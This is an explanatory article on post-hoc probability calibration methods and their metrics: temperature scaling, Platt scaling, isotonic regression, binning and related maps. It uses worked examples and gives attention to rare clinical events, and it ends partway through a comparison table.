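# Temperature scaling and other post-hoc calibration methods: what was found for neural networks and how far it holds on small clinical datasets

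## What does it mean for predicted probabilities to be calibrated?

A trained classifier takes a description of a case, such as an image, a document, or a patient's age and blood results, and returns a probability for each class the case could belong to. These probabilities are often systematically wrong. For example, of the cases to which a model assigns a 90% probability, perhaps only 70% turn out as predicted. Post-hoc calibration methods use cases with known outcomes to measure this mismatch and fit a small correction to the probabilities, without changing the classifier.

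John Platt published one of the standard calibration methods in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Interest grew after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated and that temperature scaling, a correction with a single fitted number, usually corrected most of the error. Clinical researchers have the same problem, but their models predict one event, such as death within 28 days, that is often rare. Their data may cover only a few hundred or a few thousand patients.

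### From scores to probabilities

A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two outcomes, a single logit is enough. It is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a risk of 50% has a logit of 0, a risk of 20% a logit of −1.39 and a risk of 3% a logit of −3.48. Anyone can compute this number from a predicted risk, so a logistic regression or a collection of decision trees has logits too. Logits are convenient for corrections because they can be stretched or shifted freely and still convert back to probabilities between 0 and 1.

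Researchers fit the classifier on a training set, which clinical statisticians call the development set. They then freeze this base model and fit the correction, or calibration map, on a separate calibration set. They use separate cases because the base model was fitted to the training cases, so its probabilities look better on those than they will on new ones. Finally, they measure how well the result works on a test set used in neither step. Guo and colleagues point out that the cases used to tune a network's settings can also serve as the calibration set.

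### Calibration of what?

A risk model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. Among the patients to whom it assigns a risk of 20%, for example, about 20% have the event. The model can be calibrated even if some of those patients have a true risk of 5% and others 40%, as long as about 20% of the group have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this moderate calibration. Strong calibration, which they consider utopian, requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of patient characteristics.

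Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to rank patients by risk. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it does not show whether the predicted risks themselves are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

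The 2019 paper describes a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

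The discussion so far has covered one event with one probability. With many classes, it is less obvious which probabilities should match which frequencies, and three definitions of calibration are in use.

Confidence calibration concerns only the predicted class. A classifier's confidence is its highest probability, and confidence calibration requires, for example, that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 be correct. Guo and colleagues measured this form of calibration.

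Full calibration requires that, among cases with the same list of predicted probabilities, each class occurs as often as its probability in the list. This is stricter than requiring calibration only for the class predicted as most likely, because a classifier can meet that requirement and still divide the remaining probability wrongly among the other classes. Such errors can matter a good deal when, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, one of the less likely outcomes has severe consequences.

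Event-risk calibration, the notion clinicians use, concerns the probability of one specific event. When there are only two outcomes, it is the same as full calibration, because the probability of "no event" is one minus the probability of the event.

Event-risk calibration differs from confidence calibration, even with two outcomes, because confidence calibration pools predictions of different classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) raises this objection for problems with three or more classes, but it is also easy to see with two classes when the event is rare.

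A model can have perfect confidence calibration even when its predicted risks are far from the observed event rates. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have the event. A model assigns a risk of 10% to 900 patients and 90% to the other 100, and 15 events occur in each group. It therefore predicts "no event" for the 900 and "event" for the 100, with 90% confidence in both cases. These predictions are correct for 885 patients in the large group and 15 in the small one, so accuracy is 90%, the same as confidence. But only 15% of the patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event, and the average predicted risk is 18% when the event rate is 3%.

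These numbers are contrived, but the mechanism is real. When few patients have the event, accuracy depends mostly on the patients who don't, so it can mask large errors in the predictions for the few at high risk. Even if no predicted risk exceeds 50%, so that errors can't cancel across classes, clinically important errors look small on the confidence scale. A model that predicts a 6% risk when the true risk is 3% has a confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 97%, but the risk it gives the doctor is twice the true one.

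### Measuring the gap

The oldest tool for checking calibration is the reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the predicted probability. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Medical papers usually draw a smooth curve instead of bins and call it a calibration curve.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

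ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |oₘ − pₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, n the total, oₘ the observed frequency in the bin and pₘ the mean prediction. In the version of Guo and colleagues, oₘ is the accuracy in the bin and pₘ the mean confidence. For event risk, they are the share of patients with the event and the mean predicted risk. The 1,000 patients above give this:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
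|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 15 | 1.7% | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 90% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.750 | 0.075 |

The ECE for event risk is 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.15. When ECE is computed on confidence instead, the same predictions all fall in a single bin with mean confidence 90% and accuracy 90%, so the ECE is 0. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it is.

Binning can also hide miscalibration when events are rare. If a model predicts 1% for half the patients and 5% for the other half, but both halves have a 3% risk, ten equal-width bins put everyone in the lowest bin, where the mean prediction and the observed frequency are both 3%. The ECE is then 0, even though the model's distinction between the halves is pure noise. *TCE* (2023), which proposes a measure built on statistical tests, found that a large majority of predictions fell in one bin on two real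 datasets with severe class imbalance. On one of them, several classifiers had a small ECE although the test-based measure indicated that none was well calibrated. The ECE is also biased in small samples.

Clinical statisticians more often fit a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the predicted logits:

logit(probability of the event) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration intercept a should be 0 and the calibration slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. In machine-learning terms, the model is overconfident. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close to the average.

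Calibration-in-the-large measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. It is the value of a estimated with b fixed at 1. A negative value means that the model overestimates risk, and a positive value means that it underestimates it. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out the two regressions side by side. Many medical papers, including Van Calster and colleagues (2019) and Ebrahim's *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), report calibration-in-the-large as the "calibration intercept", which is easily confused with the intercept fitted along with the slope. For the table above, the slope is 0.53 and the intercept fitted with it is −2.91, while calibration-in-the-large is −3.24. A cruder measure of the same thing is the ratio of observed to expected events, which is ideally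 1 and here is 30/180, or 0.17.

Real models can be miscalibrated too, though less severely. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so its predicted risks were too extreme and too high.

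A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 still do not guarantee calibration, because two numbers can only describe a straight line on the logit scale, and the true curve may bend around it. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, proposed a summary that follows the bends. One fits a smooth curve c of the outcomes against the predicted risks, then averages the distance between prediction and curve over all patients:

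ICI = (1/n) Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ − c(p̂ᵢ)|

The ICI is similar to the ECE for event risk but uses a smooth curve instead of bins. Because it averages over patients, a gap at risks that very few patients have barely affects it. Austin and Steyerberg compared models of 30-day mortality after a heart attack on 6,932 patients. The ICI was 0.014 for logistic regression and 0.027 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The largest gap anywhere on the curve was instead smaller for random forests, at 0.066 compared with 0.238 for logistic regression, though the confidence intervals were very wide.

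### Proper scores, and what a later correction can change

The measures above assess calibration alone, while two older scores, the Brier score and log loss, measure the quality of the predictions as a whole. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Some authors sum the squares over all classes, which doubles the score when there are two.) Log loss is the mean of −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and it becomes infinite if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of zero.

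Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If a patient's true risk is 20%, a forecast of 20% has the lowest expected Brier score, 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.17, and a forecast of 0% has 0.20.

The example already contains the split on which much of the research relies. For a group of patients with the same predicted risk p, of whom a share c have the event, the average Brier score is

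(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The term (p − c)² is the calibration error, the penalty for being wrong about the group's frequency. The term c(1 − c) is the refinement error, which arises because the group mixes patients who will have the event with patients who will not. The 10% forecast above had a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement error of 0.16. Averaging each term over all groups gives the two errors for the whole model. Frederick Sanders introduced this decomposition for the Brier score in 1963, and Jochen Bröcker extended it to proper scoring rules in 2009. For log loss, the calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the refinement error is the entropy of the outcome.

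Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement error equals the lowest expected score that post-hoc calibration could reach by applying any function to the model's predictions. The calibration error is how far the model's own expected score exceeds that minimum. The best possible function replaces each prediction with the actual frequency of the outcome among cases that received that prediction.

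A calibration map cannot lower the refinement error, because its only input is the prediction, so two patients with the same predicted risk before recalibration still share the same predicted risk after it. The map can merge groups of patients with different predicted risks, which can increase the refinement error, but it cannot split a group. A strictly increasing map keeps the groups the same and leaves the refinement error unchanged. So if the expected Brier score falls after recalibration, the calibration error must have fallen by at least as much. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this to rank calibration methods by how much they improve the score. Chance also affects the score on a finite test set, so the argument is most reliable when the test set is large.

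The split also explains why we can conclude so little from a low ECE. We can compare the original predictions for the 1,000 patients with two alternatives. One assigns every patient the event rate of 3%. The other is the best possible map, which assigns each group its observed frequency.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10% or 90% | 0.15 | 0.0900 | 0.0625 | 0.0275 | 0.71 |
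| 3% for everyone | 0 | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.50 |
| Observed frequency: 1.7% or 15% | 0 | 0.0275 | 0 | 0.0275 | 0.71 |

Predicting 3% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients need attention. The map to 1.7% and 15% also has an ECE of 0, but it identifies 100 patients with five times the average risk. The two sets of predictions differ in refinement error and in AUC.

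The Brier score also ranks them correctly, but by a margin of only 0.0016. At a 3% event rate, a constant prediction of 3% scores 0.0291, so even an excellent model has little room to improve on it. The constant prediction also beats the original predictions by a wide margin because they were so poorly calibrated. Interpreting a Brier score at a low event rate therefore requires comparing it with the constant prediction's score.

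Replacing confidence with a constant can also make a large neural network look well calibrated. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) used 10,000 images to calibrate a widely used image classifier with 1,000 classes, and tested it on 40,000 others. They replaced the network's confidence on every image with its accuracy on the calibration images, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.1%. The ECE, computed on confidence, fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, compared with 2.6% after temperature scaling. Log loss, a proper score, improved from 0.65 to 0.57 with temperature scaling but worsened to 1.45 with the constant. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported only accuracy and variants of the ECE, and they note that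 Guo and colleagues (2017) put their log loss results in the appendix. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they want every new study of calibration to report a proper score beside the ECE.

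## How do Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling work?

Researchers fit almost every calibration map by minimizing a proper score on the calibration set, usually log loss and sometimes squared error. The methods differ mainly in the family of functions they allow. A family with one or two parameters can make only a simple correction. A step function with many steps can follow almost any rising pattern in the calibration set, including one that arose by chance.

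Eight patients are enough to see the difference. Suppose a base model gave them these risks, sorted from low to high:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Event (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model predicted a 10% risk for patient 3, who had the event, and a 90% risk for patient 6, who did not, so it looks overconfident. Eight cases are too few to calibrate a real model, but they keep the arithmetic short enough to follow by hand.

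### Platt scaling

A support vector machine gives each case a score, positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other. The score is not a probability. One could train the machine to produce probabilities directly, but Platt (1999) objected that it would then lose its sparseness, which means that its predictions would no longer depend on only a part of the training cases. Platt trained the machine in the usual way and then fitted an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, that turns its scores into probabilities:

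calibrated probability = σ(a × z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the base model's score. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and the intercept b moves all of them up or down.

When z is a logit, this is the regression that clinical statisticians use to measure the calibration slope and intercept. They call the correction logistic recalibration. For the 1,000 patients with predicted risks of 10% and 90% in the previous section, the regression gave a slope of 0.53 and an intercept of −2.91. A risk of 10% has a logit of −2.20, so the corrected logit is 0.53 × (−2.20) − 2.91 = −4.08, which is a risk of 1.7%. A risk of 90% becomes 15%. Both match the observed frequencies because there are only two groups and a line can always pass through two points, but with more groups the match is usually not exact.

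The sigmoid also has a justification from probability theory. Suppose the scores of patients with the event follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, and the scores of the others follow one with mean μ₀ and the same variance s². Bayes' theorem then gives the log odds of the event at score z:

log odds = z × (μ₁ − μ₀)/s² + (μ₀² − μ₁²)/(2s²) + log(event rate/(1 − event rate))

This is a straight line in z, so it needs only a slope and an intercept. The event rate affects only the intercept. If the two variances differ, a term in z² remains. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) adds a squared term to the formula for this reason, a method called quadratic scaling. Unequal variances are a particular concern when one class is much rarer than the other, according to *Probability calibration* in the user guide for scikit-learn, a Python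 machine learning library.

Platt's original method minimizes log loss on smoothed labels. With N₊ events and N₋ non-events in the data, the target for an event is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and the target for a non-event is 1/(N₋ + 2) instead of 0. The change is small for 30 events among 1,000 patients, where the targets are 0.969 and 0.001, but large for the eight patients, where they are 0.83 and 0.17. Fitted to the logits of the eight patients, the slope a is 0.44 with the plain labels and 0.27 with the smoothed ones, and the intercept is 0 either way because the example is symmetric. A predicted risk of 98% becomes 85% with the plain labels and 74% with the smoothed ones.

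Smoothing also keeps the slope finite when every event in the calibration set has a higher score than every non-event. With plain labels, a steeper curve would always fit such data better, so the slope would grow without limit. With smoothed targets, an infinitely steep curve has an infinite loss.

Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that the Platt scaling loss is convex in its two parameters, so any minimum is the global one. The published pseudocode for the method had a bug in its loss calculation, and even after Lin and colleagues fixed it, the algorithm averaged 589 numerical overflows per problem on one of their two datasets. Their replacement, Newton's method with a check on the size of each step, had none.

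Why smooth at all? According to Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, it was meant to make up for fitting the sigmoid on the same cases as the support vector machine. A sigmoid fitted to training cases comes out too steep, and the usual remedy now is a separate calibration set. Cross-validation can supply one without setting any cases aside permanently. The default procedure in scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* has these steps:

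1. Split the data into five parts.
2. For each part, train a copy of the base model on the other four parts.
3. Fit a calibration map to that copy's predictions on the part it has not seen.
4. For a new case, average the calibrated probabilities from the five pairs of model and map.

An alternative setting pools the held-out predictions from all five parts, fits one calibration map to them, and applies it to a base model trained on all the data. This takes less computation, but it loses the small gain in accuracy that averaging several models usually gives.

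**Logits or probabilities.** Most classifiers return a probability p, which can be fed to the sigmoid directly or converted to a logit first. The two choices give different calibration maps.

Platt scaling can leave a well-calibrated model alone when it is applied to logits, because a = 1 and b = 0 leave every prediction unchanged. No choice of a and b does this when it is applied to probabilities. For example, a = 5.49 and b = −2.75 preserve predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, but change 1% to 6.3% and 0 to 6.0%. This happens because every 0.04 step in probability multiplies the corrected odds by the same factor, although the actual odds rise more than fivefold between risks of 1% and 5% and only 17% between 50% and 54%. The distortion is serious for rare events, where nearly all predictions are low.

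The version of Platt scaling that scikit-learn applies has depended on the release and the model. In release 1.2, according to the source code in scikit-learn's *Calibration of predicted probabilities*, the routine used a model's decision function (its raw score) if it had one, and otherwise its predicted probabilities. A random forest has no decision function, so its probabilities went straight into the sigmoid. According to the documentation of November 2026, scikit-learn now prefers predicted probabilities for every model and converts them to logits before fitting the sigmoid. "Platt scaling" in a paper that used this library can therefore mean either version.

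A random forest can return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the logit infinite, so software has to replace it with a large finite value. In temperature scaling, scikit-learn adds a tiny constant to the probability before taking its logarithm, while Berta and colleagues keep the logarithm from falling below about −90.

### Isotonic regression

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed isotonic regression for calibration in 2002. It assumes only that a higher prediction should never receive a lower calibrated probability. Among all functions that satisfy this condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set:

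minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(pᵢ))², subject to m(pᵢ) ≤ m(pⱼ) whenever pᵢ ≤ pⱼ

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i had the event and 0 if not, and m is the calibration map. m has no preset formula. The solution is a step function, and the data determine how many steps it has and where they lie.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it in one pass. It sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each case's own label as its value. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives both their average, which is the constant with the smallest squared error for the block. For the eight patients, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it runs like this:

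1. Patients 1, 2 and 3 have the values 0, 0, 1. These never fall, so nothing changes.
2. Patient 4 has the value 0, which is lower than patient 3's value of 1. The algorithm merges the two at 0.5, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5.
3. Patient 5 has the value 1, which is higher than 0.5 and can stay.
4. Patient 6 has the value 0, which is lower than 1. The algorithm merges patients 5 and 6 at 0.5. The previous block also has the value 0.5, so there is no fall and no further merging. Had the new average been below 0.5, all four patients would have ended up in one block.
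5. Patients 7 and 8 have the value 1 and stay there.

The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Its average is 0.5, the same as the event rate among the eight, because replacing labels with block averages never changes their sum.

Patients 3 to 6 now share one probability, although the base model gave them risks from 10% to 90%. Such ties can change the AUC. There are 16 pairs of a patient with the event and a patient without it, and the original predictions ranked 13 of them correctly, an AUC of 0.81. Isotonic regression raises the AUC to 0.88, because a tie counts as half a correct pair and the model had ranked three of the four pairs within the block in the wrong order. On new patients, ties more often lower the AUC. If patients with higher predictions in the block really do have a higher risk, the tie loses that information. When the ranking must stay exactly as it was, scikit-learn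 recommends the sigmoid instead.

A more serious problem is that isotonic regression regularly gives probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Every case with a lower prediction than the lowest-ranked event gets 0, and every case with a higher prediction than the highest-ranked non-event gets 1. If a single patient with a probability of 0 has the event, the average log loss over the whole test set is infinite.

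This is likely when events are rare. Suppose the calibration set has 30 events and no predictions are tied. A future patient with the event is as likely as any of those 30 to have the lowest prediction among the 31, so about one future event in 31 will fall below all 30 and receive a risk of 0 or very close to it. If the test set has 100 events, there is a 77% chance (100/130) that the lowest-ranked of the 130 events is in the test set. The log loss will then usually be infinite, however good the base model is.

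The Brier score stays finite because the squared error for one patient is at most 1. Log loss can be infinite, so Berta and colleagues made improvement in the Brier score the main measure in their CalArena benchmark. Other researchers replace predictions of 0 with a tiny number, but the log loss then depends heavily on which number they choose. With 10⁻¹⁵, each patient who had the outcome despite a prediction of 0 adds 34.5 to the total, about as much as 50 patients with a prediction of 50%.

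### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 as the simplest version of Platt scaling for several classes. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling has one parameter, the temperature T. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. A temperature above 1 moves them closer together, and they all approach 1/K as T goes to infinity, where K is the number of classes. A temperature below 1 makes the predictions more extreme, and the probability of the top class approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

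Suppose a network gives an image logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the first class has a probability of 54.6/58.3 = 0.936. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, with exponentials of 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the first class's probability falls to 7.39/10.04 = 0.736. The other two probabilities rise from 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.164 and 0.100.

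With two outcomes, temperature scaling gives the probability σ(z/T), where z is the logit. Dividing the logit by T is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. For example, a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds become √9 = 3 to 1, so the probability falls to 0.75. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so it stays the same at any T.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro proved that, among all maps that multiply the vector of logits by a matrix and add a constant for each class, only temperature scaling never changes a predicted class. Any more flexible method with the same guarantee must therefore be nonlinear in the logits.

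Temperature scaling preserves the order of classes within one case, but with three or more classes it can change the order of cases by confidence. For example, a second image with logits of 2.5, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.924 at T = 1, below the 0.936 of the image above. At T = 2 its confidence is 0.776, above the first image's 0.736. The order changes because a higher temperature moves probability to the other classes, and the first image has two plausible alternatives while the second has one. With a single event and one logit per patient, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same.

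**Fitting.** Guo and colleagues choose T by minimizing log loss on the calibration set. The problem becomes simple when one works with β = 1/T. The loss for a single case with true class y is

−β × z_y + log Σₖ exp(β × zₖ)

The first term is linear in β. The second is convex, because its second derivative is the variance of the logits when a class is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. The total over all cases is therefore also convex, with a single minimum that any simple search will find. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimizer, which took a fraction of a second. As a function of T, the loss need not be convex, since it levels off towards log K at high temperatures.

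At the temperature T that minimizes log loss on the calibration set, the log loss equals the average entropy of the scaled predictions, which is the log loss expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident model starts with a log loss above its average entropy, and raising T to this value makes the two equal.

For the eight patients, log loss is 0.683 at T = 1, reaches its minimum of 0.555 at T = 2.3, and is back up to 0.592 at T = 5. At T = 2.3 the corrected risks are as follows, next to the results of isotonic regression:

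| Predicted risk | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

On these eight patients, the Brier score is 0.226 before correction, 0.190 after temperature scaling and 0.125 after isotonic regression. The last score is very weak evidence that isotonic regression is better, because it has the lowest squared error of any non-decreasing map on the cases used to fit it. It therefore always scores at least as well as temperature scaling on those cases, and only new cases can show which map is better.

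The fit has a unique solution as long as the calibration set contains at least one misclassified case. In the example, the model misclassifies patients 3 and 6. If both had had the opposite outcome, all eight predictions would have been correct, and the loss would keep falling as T approached 0, turning every prediction into a certainty. This may be right if the classes are perfectly separable, but Mattei and Loureiro think it more likely that the calibration set is too small. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values.

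Temperature scaling can use the logarithms of the predicted probabilities instead of the network's logits. For each case, the two differ only by a constant, which the softmax cancels, so the result is the same. The method therefore works on any classifier that returns probabilities. Berta and colleagues compared the two inputs on image classifiers and found that the Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal.

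Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test whether probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event were calibrated. Cox's parameter β equals 1/T, so a β below 1 corresponds to a temperature above 1 and means that the forecasts vary too much. The calibration slope in medical papers comes from the same line of work, but it is estimated in a regression that also has an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks.

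### Binning methods and repairs to isotonic regression

Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001, is the simplest method. It divides the range of predictions into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of cases, and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. With four bins of two, the eight patients would get 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, the same as with isotonic regression. However, isotonic regression finds the boundaries from the data and keeps the values from falling as the predictions rise. In histogram binning, a higher bin can by chance have a lower observed frequency than the bin below it, which reverses the ranking of patients between the two bins.

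Bayesian binning into quantiles, which Naeini and colleagues published in 2015, averages the predictions from many possible sets of bins, each with equal numbers of cases per bin. Sets that make the calibration outcomes more probable get more weight. The average is smoother than a single histogram, but Guo and colleagues found the method about a thousand times slower to fit than temperature scaling.

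Centred isotonic regression removes the flat steps. It runs the same algorithm but assigns each block's value only to the block's centre, which is the mean of its predictions, and joins the centres with straight lines. In the example, the block with the two lowest patients is centred at a prediction of 0.035 and has a value of 0, and the middle block is centred at 0.5 and has a value of 0.5. A prediction of 0.30 lies between these centres and becomes 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.035)/(0.5 − 0.035) = 0.28, and a prediction of 0.70 becomes 0.72. The four patients in the middle block are no longer tied. The two ends can still be flat, so some probabilities can still be exactly 0 or 1.

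Venn-Abers prediction, from a 2015 paper by Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, does remove the zeros and ones. For each new patient, one adds the patient to the calibration set twice, once as a non-event and once as an event, and runs isotonic regression both times. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, and the gap between them shows how much a single case can move the answer. The standard way to merge them into one number is

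p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁)

Suppose a ninth patient has a predicted risk of 99%. If this patient is labelled a non-event, patients 7 to 9 have the labels 1, 1, 0, which the algorithm merges at 2/3, so p₀ = 0.67. If the patient is labelled an event, p₁ = 1. The merged probability is 1/(1 − 0.67 + 1) = 0.75, whereas plain isotonic regression gives 1. For a patient with a predicted risk of 1%, the same procedure gives p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1/3 and a merged probability of 0.25. The new patient's block always includes their own assigned label, so p₁ is never 0 and p₀ is never 1. The merged probability therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, and log loss stays finite.

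### Smooth curves with more freedom

Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2017, is close to Platt scaling but has three parameters:

calibrated probability = σ(a × log p − b × log(1 − p) + c)

With a = b, beta calibration is Platt scaling on logits, and with a = b = 1 and c = 0 it leaves the predictions unchanged. Unlike Platt scaling, it can correct low and high risks differently. When p is close to 0, log(1 − p) is nearly 0, so a has much more effect than b, and the reverse holds when p is close to 1. The name comes from the assumption that the predictions within each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. For a rare event, the third parameter may add little. If no predicted risk exceeds 10%, −log(1 − p) never exceeds 0.105, so the data provide little information about b.

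Spline calibration drops the fixed formula. It fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces and adds to the loss a penalty on the curve's total curvature:

loss on the calibration set + λ × ∫ S″(x)² dx

S is the curve and λ sets the penalty for bending. A large λ forces S towards a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the data closely. The formula does not force the curve to rise everywhere, so it can change the ranking. A variant fits the spline to the cumulative number of events, which is less noisy than the frequencies, and uses the spline's slope as the calibrated probability.

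Ensemble temperature scaling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, mixes the temperature-scaled prediction with two others, the original prediction and a uniform one:

calibrated probability = w₁ × TS(p) + w₂ × p + w₃ × 1/K

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the free parameters are T and two of the weights. Each of the three parts keeps the classes in order or treats them equally, so the predicted class does not change. However, the uniform part sets a minimum predicted risk. With two outcomes and w₃ = 0.04, this minimum is 2%, which matters if the event rate is 3%.

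### Several classes

One-versus-rest calibration extends the binary methods to K classes. It fits a separate map for each class against all the others, applies all K maps to a new case, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because the maps are fitted separately, this can change the predicted class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning raised the test error of one network from 22.6% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression raised it only to 23.2%, and temperature scaling did not change it.

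Guo and colleagues also introduced two methods that treat all classes together and have more freedom than temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, so the new logit of class k is aₖzₖ + bₖ. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones:

new logits = W × z + b

W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K intercepts. Vector scaling and matrix scaling both minimize log loss, as temperature scaling does. Vector scaling has 2K parameters and matrix scaling has K(K + 1). That is 6 and 12 parameters for 3 classes, 200 and 10,100 for 100 classes, and 2,000 and about a million for 1,000 classes. With a single logit for a yes-or-no outcome, matrix scaling reduces to Platt scaling.

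Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues published in 2019, applies the same formula to the logarithms of the probabilities. It extends beta calibration to more than two classes and has the same form as beta calibration when there are only two. Because it has so many parameters, the method penalizes the intercepts and the entries of W that connect different classes. Structured matrix scaling, by Berta and colleagues, sets a separate penalty for each group of parameters and relaxes the penalties as the calibration set grows.

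### The methods side by side

For a clinical model, it matters whether a map can raise or lower the average risk without also changing how spread out the risks are. Maps with a free intercept, such as Platt scaling, can do this. When Platt scaling is fitted to plain 0/1 labels, the average corrected risk on the calibration set equals the event rate, because the intercept b minimises the loss only when the two are equal. Temperature scaling can change the average only by moving every risk towards or away from 50%.

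The upper rows of the table apply to a yes-or-no outcome, and the last two to K classes.

| Method | Fitted parameters | Shape of the map | Effect on ranking | Can shift the average risk on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Straight line through zero on the logit scale | None | No |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | Weighted mix with the original and a uniform prediction | None | No |
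| Platt scaling on logits | 2 | Straight line on the logit scale | None if the slope is positive | Yes |
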